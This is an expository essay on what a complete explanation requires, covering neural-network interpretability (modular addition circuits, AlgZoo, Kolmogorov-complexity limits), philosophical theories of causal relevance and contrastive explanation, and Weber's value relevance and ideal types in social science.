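Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times reports him as saying that a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different when it is active together with one for socks, so understanding the neurons one by one does not guarantee a complete picture. Llama's 459,000 neurons form about 105 billion pairs. Researchers can check the pairs that matter for one answer, but they would need some other kind of argument to show that *no* pair has a hidden function.

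### Networks small enough to understand

Very small networks give some idea of what full understanding requires, because the number of parts is no longer a problem. In the best-known case, Nanda and colleagues analysed a network in 2023 that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 is 7.

The network represents each number as a position on a circle. It computes the cosines and sines of the angles for *a* and *b*, then combines them to get the position of *a* + *b*, using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its counterpart for sines. It then scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The right answer gets the highest score, which is 1.

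With one circle, the right answer would barely beat the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually far off on another. Nobody taught the network trigonometry. The researchers found the procedure by studying the network's weights and activations, then checked it with ablations. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variance in the logits.

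This is an excellent explanation, but it does not carry over even to closely related networks. In the 2023 paper *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks with a slightly different design learn a different procedure for the same task. Existing accounts of these related networks described what a layer of neurons computes, but not how the neurons compute it when they can only add inputs and set negative sums to zero. A year later, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate the whole area. Several groups had studied such networks closely by then, and every number in them had been available from the start.

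In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some of them are trained to pick out the second-largest number in a short series. The center's researchers thought they had more or less fully understood one with 32 weights, which handles three numbers. They had not fully understood one with 432 weights, which handles ten, despite a lot of work.

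All 432 weights would fit on a page. The network is still hard to understand fully, partly because the center defines full understanding as being able to estimate from the weights how often the network will be right, about as accurately as one could by testing it on random examples with the same amount of computing. A program that kept track of the two largest numbers so far would never make mistakes, so that description doesn't explain why this network gets about one answer in twenty wrong. A full explanation has to cover those mistakes too, and they may not follow any neat rule. Someone who only wanted to know roughly how the network works might be satisfied much sooner.

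### Why a short account must be wrong somewhere

Shrisha Rao proved a theorem about this difficulty in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that stands in for the network, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs (its Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a network's outputs is a million bits long. If a thousand-bit explanation agreed with the network on every input, it would also be a program that reproduces those outputs, so the shortest such program would be at most a thousand bits long, not a million. Any explanation much simpler than the network must therefore give a different output for at least one input.

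The proof is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition and does not establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. For example, a network might sort whole numbers up to a billion into odd and even and misclassify a thousand of them, scattered at random. The very short explanation "It looks at the last digit" would correctly predict 99.9999% of its answers. Predicting the rest would require a list of the thousand exceptions, which would be far longer than the rule.

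The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest equivalent program, not with the size of the network. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 weights, yet "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" gives the same answers in one line. Nobody knows how short an equivalent program for Llama could be, and there is no general method for finding out, because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. The theorem concerns only behavioural faithfulness, which means matching the network's outputs, so that one line satisfies it while leaving out the circles, which were the interesting part. An account of the network's internal steps has to match much more, so it may need to be even longer.

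Rao also shows that the length of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. An explanation in the form of a table that divides each input's range into ten steps needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. This is a worst case, since a network that only adds up its twenty inputs needs no table. A more encouraging result for interpretability researchers is that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to hold for a limited set of inputs rather than for everything a model does, and most circuits are explanations of this kind.

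Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model about a billion times. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same, and the large one would have been unnecessary. They cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

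This is a good argument against a short account of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short account of how it works. An encyclopedia contains too much to summarise in a paragraph, but a paragraph can explain that its articles are in alphabetical order and refer to one another. Similarly, a language model has presumably stored many separate facts, such as the capitals of fifty states, but an explanation of how it looks them up need not list them. How much of a model's size comes from stored facts and how much from complicated procedures is an empirical question that the argument from terabytes does not answer.

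Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger point is that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, which are often where a system does something dangerous. They mention a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. An explanation can be right about nearly every input and still be useless to someone worried about the others. Whether the missing 0.0001% matters depends on what is in it, which can't be judged from the explanation's length.

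### Gases, forests and chess programs

The usual reply to these arguments is that a description can leave out almost everything and still be accurate. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and no one could list their positions and speeds. But the ideal gas law relates the air's pressure to its volume, temperature and amount, with very small errors for ordinary purposes. It can be this accurate because it doesn't predict what any one molecule will do.

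*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, grants that such descriptions work but argues that they are unlikely to help much with AI. Its argument relies on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The solar system is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Ecosystems often seem to be irreducible. The essay argues that advanced AI systems acting in the world will plausibly be irreducible too, so studying their circuits will not reveal in advance what they will do. Simplified models could still make reliable predictions, but only about a few things.

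The argument rests on an analogy with biology, not a proof, and it concerns prediction more than explanation. The ecologists quoted in the essay acknowledge that people can often explain what an ecosystem did afterward. Similarly, a researcher may need to run Llama to find out that it will answer "Austin", but can then explain the answer through the intermediate step "Texas". A reader of the essay objected that a few facts can still be enough to predict something important. For example, anyone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it.

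The comparison with gases has its own weakness. The gas law works because a huge number of molecules collide at random and their differences average out, so swapping any two changes nothing. The same ecologists point out that many systems have too few parts for this, or parts that depend too much on their neighbours. In a forest, one can predict roughly how many oaks there will be, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Language models seem to have properties of both kinds. Their average loss barely changes when researchers drop nine tenths of the weakest activations, much as the pressure of a gas hardly depends on any one molecule. But suppressing just two of Llama's 459,000 neurons, those in the "Texas" group, was enough to make it name the wrong capitals. An accurate short description of that behaviour must include those two neurons, which nobody could have identified from their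 size or number, though it can leave out nearly all the others.

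## Should an explanation include every cause, or only those that made a difference?

A boy throws a red brick at a window, and the window breaks. The brick weighs 2.3 kilograms and hits the glass at ten metres per second. The air slows it a little, the gravity of Mars pulls on it very slightly, and the light it reflects warms the pane by an amount too small to measure. All of this affects the glass in some way, but most people would explain the break by mentioning only the brick. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer is a small part of the real explanation or nearly all of it.

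### The complete causal story

Around 1980 the American philosopher Peter Railton imagined an ideal explanatory text, which would contain everything relevant to what is being explained. For the window, it would trace the boy's movements, the brick's path and the cracks in the glass, and give the laws behind them, down to the molecules. Nobody will ever write such a text, but Railton thought that an ordinary explanation succeeds if it gives correct information about what the text would contain. "A brick hit it" does this by ruling out every text in which frost broke the window.

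David Lewis similarly wrote in 1986 that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. Mentioning any of them partly explains the crash. The information can also be negative. If a foreign leader drops dead and someone asks why a CIA agent was in the room, "coincidence" is an explanation, because the questioner learns from it that there was no plot.

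Neither of them thought that a longer answer is always better. They separated what the complete explanation contains from how much of it to tell someone, and treated the second as a practical matter. Many of the "new mechanists" do the same. These philosophers hold that explaining how a thing works means describing its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces this approach to the late twentieth century. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the new mechanist Craver places every model of a mechanism somewhere between a sketch with gaps and an ideally complete description, which he compares to Railton's text. He adds that the complete description would be useless for prediction and "utterly unilluminating to human beings".

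Carl Craver and David Kaplan later called the corresponding norm Salmon-completeness, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A description meets it if it includes all the factors relevant to the explanandum and no others, so even this demanding norm does not require every factor. How much it requires depends on what counts as relevant. If every physical influence on the glass is relevant, Mars belongs in the description. Lewis came close to accepting this in 2000, when he proposed that whatever affects how or when an event happens is to some degree a cause of it.

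### Removing what made no difference

On the rival view, Mars was never part of the explanation, so leaving it out omits nothing. James Woodward's 2003 test for relevance is to intervene on one factor, leave alone everything that factor doesn't affect, and see whether the outcome being explained changes. The window would still break if the brick were painted blue, but it might survive if the brick were swapped for a 20-gram pebble, so the brick's mass is relevant and its colour is not.

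The test also excludes things that merely go together, such as shark attacks and ice cream sales. In Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knew very little biology might find this less surprising because of the pills, but the man would not become pregnant without them either. For Woodward, an explanation lets people answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and it is deeper if it answers more of them.

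Craver supports this view with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. The animals had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap. Three of seven learned to do so. When Povinelli turned the tube over, the trap was on top and harmless, but they kept avoiding it. They seem to have learned a rule that worked without learning why it worked, so they could not tell when the trap no longer mattered.

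Woodward's test shows that the brick's mass matters, but not how precisely to state it. In 2008, Michael Strevens proposed a procedure for deciding this. It starts with a set of true statements about the causes. Together, these statements entail the explanandum in a way that follows the actual causal process. One then removes each statement in turn. If the others still entail the explanandum, the removed statement made no difference and stays out. If they don't, one puts it back and makes it as vague as possible without breaking the entailment. J. L. Mackie had an earlier version of the idea in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*.

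Suppose that this window breaks whenever something hits it with more than 40 joules of energy. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so the brick, which weighs 2.3 kilograms and moves at ten metres per second, has ½ × 2.3 × 10² = 115 joules. An explanation of the break can leave out the brick's colour, which is not part of the calculation. It can also leave out the pull of Mars, which changes the energy by far less than the 75 joules by which the brick exceeds the threshold. It must include some information about the mass, because otherwise the object might have been a feather, and we could not conclude that the window would break. But it need not give the exact mass, because at ten metres per second anything heavier than 0.8 kilograms would break the window.

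The result depends on the order of the steps. If the mass is loosened first, to "more than 0.8 kilograms", the speed can no longer drop below ten metres per second. If the speed is loosened first, it can fall to about six, but the mass must then stay at 2.3 kilograms or more. Loosening both together avoids this dependence on order and leaves a short explanation, "something hit the window with more than 40 joules", which also covers cricket balls.

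The procedure can also make a statement too vague. "Either something hit the window with more than 40 joules, or a bomb went off next door" is vaguer still, and it too entails that the window broke. Strevens therefore requires the different ways of making a statement true to be causally contiguous, which roughly means that small changes in the physical process can lead from any of them to any other. One can go from a brick to a slightly lighter brick, and so on down to a cricket ball, but not to a bomb. Strevens also needs this requirement to handle backup causes. If Billy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Suzy's would have broken it, one can apparently delete Billy's throw and still derive that the bottle broke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens can handle this case only if the two throws are not contiguous. But it is much less clear whether two children's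 throws of similar rocks are contiguous than whether a brick and a bomb are.

Woodward's test has trouble with backup causes too. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, imagine that Alice got a tan after visiting both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. Either visit alone would have tanned her, so a simple test that removes one visit at a time counts neither as a cause. The usual fix is to test each visit while imagining the other absent, and then both count. Researchers who switch off parts of a neural network to see which ones matter can run into the same problem, because the network may produce the same answer by a second route.

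Both approaches depend on how the thing being explained is described. If the question is why the window broke into exactly these 212 pieces, the brick's exact mass and angle become relevant again. If it also covers the position of every splinter to the nearest atom, Mars may become relevant too. The dispute with Railton and Lewis is therefore partly about what people want explained. A complete account of every detail of this breaking would be close to Railton's text, while a complete account of the mere fact that the window broke needs only one line.

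### Why this rather than that

Contrastive questions make it clearer what needs explaining. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen used the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Stressing "Adam" makes it a question about why Adam ate it rather than someone else. Stressing "apple" makes it a question about why he ate that rather than, say, a pear. As with the late train, each contrast needs its own answer. Alan Garfinkel made the same point in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because the money was there. This explains why he robbed banks rather than grocery shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything.

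Around 1990 Peter Lipton turned this into a rule for selecting causes. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. His example was paresis, a form of paralysis that develops in a small share of people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. If Jones had syphilis and Smith never did, syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, even though it did not make paresis likely. But if Doe had syphilis too, it doesn't explain why Jones rather than Doe has paresis.

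Lipton's rule can exclude facts that pass the other tests. Suppose a brick broke the left of two identical panes. The thinness of the glass made a difference, since a thick pane would have survived, but it does not explain why the left pane broke rather than the right. If we ask instead why the left pane broke when a shop window next door survived an identical brick, the explanation should cite the thinness and leave out the brick.

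A contrast does not determine what kind of connection counts as explanatory. Van Fraassen left this to context too. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that he put no limit on which connections could count, so anything could explain anything. Someone who accepts astrological influence as the relevant connection could explain a death by the positions of the planets. Lipton avoids this by insisting on causes, but his rule still does not determine which contrast to use, since that depends on what the person asking wants to know.

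### Relevant details and the nerve impulse

Craver and Kaplan argued in 2020 that an explanation improves when it includes more *relevant* details, and that a contrast determines which details are relevant. Other things being equal, a model of a mechanism explains better if it contains more of the factors that account for why the system did one thing rather than another. They were replying to critics, who often accuse the new mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. Kaplan had given the critics some reason to think so when he wrote in 2011 that "the more detail, the better" applies in computational neuroscience. Craver denies holding that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

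A mechanistic explanation needs a test for which parts of a system belong to the mechanism. Craver proposed one in 2007 that extends Woodward's. Roughly, a part belongs if changing it changes what the whole system does, and changing what the whole does also changes the part. For example, damaging the hippocampus, a brain region, impairs memory for places, and having someone navigate a maze activates the hippocampus. Critics object that Woodward's test requires changing one thing while leaving the other alone, and nobody can change a whole without changing any of its parts. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, defends a revised view of Craver's test.

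The main test case for these ideas is a model of the nerve impulse. When a nerve cell fires, the voltage across its membrane rises and falls again within a few thousandths of a second. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this, based on experiments with a very thick squid nerve fibre. They gave the flow of potassium ions through the membrane as *g* × *n*⁴ × (*V* − *E*), where *g* is the maximum conductance, *V* is the voltage, *E* is the voltage at which potassium stops flowing, and *n* is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with the voltage. When *n* is one half, the membrane conducts potassium at one sixteenth of its maximum. The formula for sodium is similar, but has *m*³*h* in place of *n*⁴. When the voltage rises, *m* grows quickly and opens the flow, while *h* shrinks more slowly and shuts it off.

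The equations predicted that an impulse would travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, close to the measured speed of 21.2. But Hodgkin and Huxley did not know how ions got through the membrane. They had fitted the rates at which *n*, *m* and *h* change to their measurements, and they warned readers not to take the success of the equations as evidence for any particular mechanism. Craver concludes that the model did not explain the impulse, much as Ptolemy's circles predicted the paths of the planets without explaining them. The model became part of an explanation as later researchers discovered the ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close.

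Craver's conclusion seems too sweeping by the standard he later defended with Kaplan. If the question is why the fibre fired rather than staying at rest after an electric shock, the equations contain most of the answer. The shock raised the voltage, which let sodium in, which raised the voltage further. This answer does not need to include how a channel opens. But if the question is why the membrane lets sodium in quickly rather than slowly when the voltage rises, the equations only restate the fact to be explained, and one needs to know about the channels to answer it. The same model therefore explains the first contrast well but barely explains the second. Another possible defence of the equations is that, like the gas law, they add up the behaviour of many parts and do not need the history of any one of them.

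Craver's warning about "filler terms" is sound whatever one thinks of the squid example. Words such as "process", "encode" and "inhibit" can stand for a known activity, but they can also hide a step that nobody understands, which makes the explanation look more complete than it is.

### Three problems, and parts within parts

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel, who are sympathetic to the mechanists, argued in 2021 that Craver and Kaplan's reply creates three new problems. The Odd Ontology Problem is that mechanisms are supposed to produce real phenomena, but "firing rather than staying at rest" is an odd phenomenon to attribute to a squid, because the staying at rest did not happen. The Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem is that every contrast has its own set of relevant factors. If each set is a separate mechanism, a single nerve fibre contains one mechanism for firing rather than resting,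 another for firing quickly rather than slowly, and so on without end. The Ontic Completeness Problem is that only a description of a mechanism, not the mechanism itself, can leave something out.

All three problems largely disappear if contrasts are part of the questions people ask, not part of the world. The fibre then has one mechanism for firing, and different questions about it require explanations that include different parts of that mechanism. This solution is convincing, and it requires mechanists to give up little except the idea that a phenomenon by itself determines what a complete explanation of it contains.

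Kohár and Krickel propose a way to find the parts of a mechanism that are relevant to a given question. They compare the actual mechanism with the one that would have produced the contrasting outcome, and measure how much the two differ. A spelling checker similarly counts the letter changes between two words, such as the one insertion that turns "cat" into "coat". In a nerve cell, pufferfish poison blocks the sodium channels, so a healthy fibre differs from a poisoned one in those channels, and they explain why one fires and the other doesn't. The potassium channels are just as much part of the mechanism, but the explanation leaves them out because they are the same in both fibres.

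The comparison works well when there is a real poisoned fibre to compare with. When someone asks only why a cell fired rather than not, the cell might have failed to fire in many ways, and it is not obvious which is closest. The number of changes also depends on what counts as one part. Plugging the sodium channels is one change if together they count as one part of the fibre, but thousands if each channel is a part.

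Franklin-Hall had already argued in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists lack a rule for choosing parts. She describes four models of how a neuron releases chemical signals in response to those it receives. The textbook model describes ions moving through channels in the membrane until packets of the chemical empty at the far end. A second model replaces some of these steps with a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the incoming signal but has no effect on the outcome. A third divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the next, and the fourth describes every atom.

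The second model presents a correlation as a cause, so Woodward's test excludes it. The test does not exclude the chunk model, because interfering with any quarter of a neuron affects the last quarter. Adding a contrast does not exclude it either, because the chunks would have behaved differently if the neuron had released nothing. Craver and Kaplan can say that the textbook model contains more relevant details, but this makes the chunk model a modest explanation, whereas Franklin-Hall thinks it is a bad one. I think the mechanists' norms leave her objection at least partly unanswered. Leask and colleagues found the same difficulty in neural networks, where "blue square" and "blue" plus "square" describe the same activations equally well.

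Franklin-Hall's fourth model raises what Kohár and Krickel call the "vertical" version of the worry about detail. A channel consists of protein chains, which consist of atoms, which consist of smaller particles. If the channel is relevant to the impulse and its atoms are relevant to the channel, then the atoms seem relevant to the impulse. A norm that excludes irrelevant details but favors adding relevant ones would then favor descriptions that extend down to the smallest particles.

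A natural reply is to keep going down only as long as the two mechanisms differ. To explain why a poisoned fibre does not fire, it helps to know that the poison fits into the opening of the channel, but not what protons are made of, since protons are the same in both fibres. This reply is not quite enough by itself, because the positions of the particles also differ between the fibres. An idea of Woodward's fills the gap. If the channels are blocked, no further fact about the particles that leaves them blocked makes any difference to whether the fibre fires. The lower level is then irrelevant *conditional on* the higher one, so the explanation can stop at the higher level. This shows that a higher-level explanation can be as good as a lower-level one, but not that the lower-level one is worse, except that it is longer.

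### Simplifying on principle

Most mechanists accept simplified models because complete ones are too hard to build or to understand. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, makes the stronger claim that sufficiently complex mechanisms require idealisation in principle. He compares Blue Brain, which reproduced part of the cortex of a 14-day-old rat in unprecedented biological detail, with Spaun, which simulated 2.5 million neurons, each in far less detail, and could perform eight different tasks.

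Miłkowski holds that a model is complete if it includes all and only the causes relevant to the phenomenon it is meant to explain. An explanation of how a mousetrap works need not say who made its metal parts, because a different manufacturer would not change whether it catches mice. Blue Brain contains more facts about neurons than Spaun does, but it is hard to say what Blue Brain explains until someone specifies a phenomenon. Spaun is meant to explain performance on eight tasks, so by Miłkowski's standard it may be closer to complete than Blue Brain, at least for those tasks.

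The mousetrap example shows that leaving things out can be right in principle. But leaving out the manufacturer does not make the description false, whereas idealisation usually means saying something false on purpose, such as that a surface has no friction. Miłkowski uses "idealisation" for both omissions and deliberate falsehoods. His list includes modelling only one of the things a mechanism does, lumping several factors into one variable, and simplifying the causal structure. Only the last of these clearly involves saying something false. He also argues that a model without such simplifications would be prone to Bonini's paradox, but that paradox is about what people can understand, which sounds like a practical limit rather than a reason in principle to leave things out.

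His better argument is that scientists already idealise the explanandum, the thing to be explained. Linguists, for example, explain how people can produce endlessly many sentences, although nobody has ever done so. If the explanandum is itself a simplification, a simple model can contain everything relevant to it. But completeness then becomes too easy to achieve, because a researcher whose model fails on unusual cases can redefine the explanandum to exclude them and call the model complete.

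### Explanations as conversation

For Strevens, the way scientists talk is like the atmosphere, which astronomers study so that they can see past it to the stars. Harding and colleagues take the opposite approach. They assume only that "because" reports a cause and that people try to be helpful when they answer questions, and they derive from this many of the preferences that other philosophers built into their definitions.

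In their model, a listener asks why something happened and assigns probabilities to several possible causal stories. When he hears "because of *X*", he rules out the stories in which *X* was not a cause. The speaker knows the true story and picks the answer whose benefit to the listener most exceeds the effort of saying and understanding it. Because the listener knows how the speaker chooses, he can also learn from what she leaves out. The value of an explanation is how much it improves the results of the listener's choices.

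Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks Alice why. He thinks it equally likely that thatch alone causes fires, that drought alone does, that both together are necessary, or that either is enough. In fact both are necessary. Whichever cause Alice mentions, Bob can rule out one of the four possibilities, so the two answers are equally informative. But he is deciding whether to replace his roof, which is worthwhile unless drought alone causes fires. "Because of the thatch" rules out that possibility, so it is the more useful answer.

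Harding and colleagues' payoffs make the advantage smaller than it sounds. Keeping the roof earns Bob 1 point if drought alone causes fires and costs him 1 point otherwise, while replacing it always scores 0. Before he hears anything, keeping it is worth −½ on average, and a perfectly rational Bob would replace it whatever Alice said. Her choice matters only if he sometimes makes mistakes. Under their rule for such a listener, with rationality set to a moderate level, he replaces the roof 62% of the time without an answer and 73% of the time if she mentions the thatch. If she mentions the drought, which is also a real cause, he replaces it 58% of the time, so a true answer can leave him worse off than no answer.

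Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener needs to decide. The model then assumes that the listener wants to be able to control the outcome in similar situations. Suppose 10% of roofs are thatched and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference during a drought, 60% of the time, while ending the drought makes a difference only for the 10% of houses with thatch, so Alice should mention the roof. If either is enough, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought, 40% of the time, while ending the drought matters for the 90% of houses without thatch, so she should mention the drought. Experiments have found the same pattern in people, who tend to cite the unusual cause when both are necessary and the usual one when either is enough. Neither Lewis's account nor Strevens's procedure predicts this by itself.

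The model also accounts for the preference for a less specific cause, which Strevens explains by abstraction. A pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Saying that it pecked because the target was scarlet is true but misleading, since a listener will assume that the speaker would have said "red" if crimson would also have worked. Strevens would object that "scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference, while Harding and colleagues would object that it leads the listener to buy the wrong targets.

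The two approaches disagree about brevity. Suppose two roommates both drank Bob's milk, and either could have emptied the carton alone. Under a strict rule against redundant causes, Alice would name only one of them to Bob. In the model, naming both is worth half a point more to Bob, who wants to confront everyone responsible, so Alice should name both unless the penalty for the extra words is more than half a point. Brevity is therefore one consideration among others, and a longer explanation can be better.

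People can also learn from the causes an explanation leaves out. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he wonders whether Charlie also minds that he forgot Charlie's birthday. If Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross and she says "because you were late", he learns that the birthday was not the problem, because otherwise she would have mentioned it. Readers of a scientific explanation can make the same inference, so if the author left out an important cause to save space, they will wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

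Harding and colleagues also use their model to answer van Fraassen. A doctor may explain a death in a road accident by bleeding, a lawyer by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a faulty brake and a town planner by the tall shrubs at the corner. Van Fraassen concluded that different contexts call for different kinds of explanatory connection. Harding and colleagues reply that all four people choose causes their audiences can use from the same causal history. This removes the problem of astrology, since the planets are not in that history in any way that matters to the audience. It also reconciles Lewis and Strevens over the brick, because even if Mars is a cause, hardly anyone who asks about a broken window has a decision that depends on it.

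The account is weakest when the audience is unknown. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of the paper, acknowledges that scientists often ask why-questions without facing any concrete decision. The control game is meant to stand in for such decisions, but it covers only some of what people want from explanations. Historians and their readers, for example, can't change the causes of the Thirty Years War. The model also assumes that the listener already knows all the possible factors and is unsure only how they are connected. Someone who has never heard of ion channels therefore can't be a listener in the model, though that person would probably learn the most from an explanation of the nerve impulse.

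## How do social scientists choose which facts to report?

Philosophers' tests for relevance exclude causes that made no difference to an event, but in social science more causes pass these tests than a report can cover. For example, youth unemployment in one town may depend on interest rates, the local schools, the bus timetable and a factory manager's low opinion of teenagers. Social scientists have therefore proposed further rules for what to report. These rules differ mainly because social scientists want different things from an explanation.

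### Values and laws

Weber took his criterion, value relevance, from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, his former colleague at Freiburg. Rickert compared a lump of coal with the Koh-i-Noor diamond. Both are unique, since no two lumps of coal have exactly the same shape. But nobody minds if the coal breaks in half, whereas breaking the diamond would destroy something people value. Rickert thought historians pick out events in much the same way. They describe an event in its own right if its uniqueness matters to some value, and otherwise treat it as one more example of its kind.

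Historians value different things, so Rickert needed a reason to think they would select the same events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007), Rickert assumed that every culture has some values that all its members accept, and that unbiased historians must agree on what these are. Both assumptions are doubtful, and Weber did without them. He accepted that values are subjective and change from one age to the next, and that each of us ranks the importance of events differently. He also denied that finding something relevant means approving of it. He wrote that prostitution is as much a cultural phenomenon as religion or money, because all three relate to things people care about.

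Many of Weber's contemporaries held that the essential part of an event is whatever falls under a law. If every banking panic begins with a rush to withdraw deposits, a historian who followed this rule would report the rush and treat the rest as accident. Weber argued that laws alone never determine a particular state of society, and that the wider a law's scope, the less we learn from it about any one case. Suppose someone asks why the American panic of 1907 led to the creation of a central bank when the panics of 1873 and 1893 did not. Depositors rushed to the banks in all three, so the rush, which is the part the law covers, cannot explain the difference.

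Weber still wanted social scientists to look for laws, but as tools. A historian who thinks one event caused another has to know what usually follows events like the first. Weber compared a complete set of social laws to a textbook of organic chemistry, which is very useful to a biologist but doesn't describe any animal or plant.

He used similar reasoning against followers of Marx who treated economic causes as the only real ones and everything else as accidental. He replied that economic conditions are just as accidental to someone who studies religion. He thought a history of banking that mentions only economic motives was no better than an economic explanation of Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. He objected to researchers who study one side and then claim to have explained the whole. He accepted one-sided research itself, and described his own journal as deliberately one-sided.

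Weber held that researchers' values determine which questions they ask, but not the answers. He defined scientific truth as "precisely what is valid for all who seek the truth", and tested this with an imaginary reader from China who shares none of the author's ideals. This reader may find the question pointless, but must accept a correct proof. Hammersley (2017) reports that social scientists now widely reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality, but argues that the ideal is mostly sound and that its critics have largely misunderstood it.

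A real difficulty for Weber's view is that some terms contain values. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an empirical claim, but to test it a researcher must decide whether well-being means pleasure, satisfaction with one's life or something else, and that decision depends partly on what is good for people. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims and argues that science should not try to eliminate them. A defender of Weber can answer that once the researcher has chosen and stated a definition, even a reader with different values can check the result. This is a good answer, but a defender who gives it concedes that values can enter in the middle of an investigation as well as at the start.

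The American philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that social science can be as objective as physics or biology even if social scientists' values determine which questions they study. He made this argument in the section of his 1961 book *The Structure of Science* known as *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*. All scientists, he wrote, select what to study according to their interests. A physiologist may study how the body keeps its temperature constant rather than how it digests fat, and nobody thinks that this choice biases the findings. The same applies to an economist who studies what keeps a free market going because he admires free markets.

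Nagel's reply shows that social scientists are not the only ones who select facts by values, but it does not refute value relevance as a rule for selecting facts. If anything, it extends the rule to physiology. Weber himself noted that doctors work from a fixed value, the health of the patient. He thought the study of culture differed because people keep changing their minds about what matters in a culture, so its historians never run out of new questions.

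The more serious objection is that value relevance excludes very little, because almost anything bears on something that somebody values. It also doesn't explain how a researcher gets from a value to a question. Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi consider this step a neglected part of Weber's theory. In *The Role of Values in the Selection and Formulation of Scientific Problems*, they try to fill it in from his ideas about personality and vocation, using killings within families as their case. Two researchers equally appalled by such killings might still study different things, one poverty and the other the police response. Their shared values explain why both consider the killings important, but not which of these causes a report should cover.

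### Deliberately one-sided pictures

Weber also argued that historians simplify by using concepts such as "feudalism" and "imperialism", which they form by choosing some traits, exaggerating them and combining them into a consistent picture. He called such a concept an ideal type. It does not describe any real country exactly, and it is not an average of several countries. "Ideal" does not mean desirable here, so there can be an ideal type of a tyranny. Weber's examples include the medieval "city economy" and a society in which the principles of handicraft govern all work, even intellectual work.

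Social scientists use ideal types for comparison. Suppose two bakers in a town sell identical bread, and one charges ten per cent more. In the ideal type of a market, where buyers are fully rational and know every price, the baker who charges more sells nothing. If he keeps a third of his customers, the ideal type is wrong about the town, but the historian can use it to see what needs explaining. Perhaps these customers are his relatives, or live next door. A list of who bought bread where would contain the same information, but without the ideal type for comparison, the historian would not see which purchases needed explaining.

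Weber insisted that an ideal type is not a hypothesis, so a mismatch with reality does not refute it, and it is hard to see what could count against one. He admitted that scholars could construct many different ideal types of capitalist culture, all from traits that really exist, and said that only success in revealing connections, causes and significance could show whether one was worth having. But a scholar attached to an ideal type can always blame its failures on the complexity of the world. It would help if scholars stated in advance how large a mismatch would be a reason to stop using an ideal type.

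### Prediction

Economists rely on ideal types more than most social scientists, and critics have long complained that the people in their theories are nothing like real people. Milton Friedman (1953) quotes one such complaint in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, that economics treats man as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". Friedman, who probably knew of Weber's ideal types through his teacher Frank Knight, thought such complaints missed the point. In his view, a good hypothesis explains much by little, picking out a few crucial elements from a mass of detail and predicting correctly from those alone.

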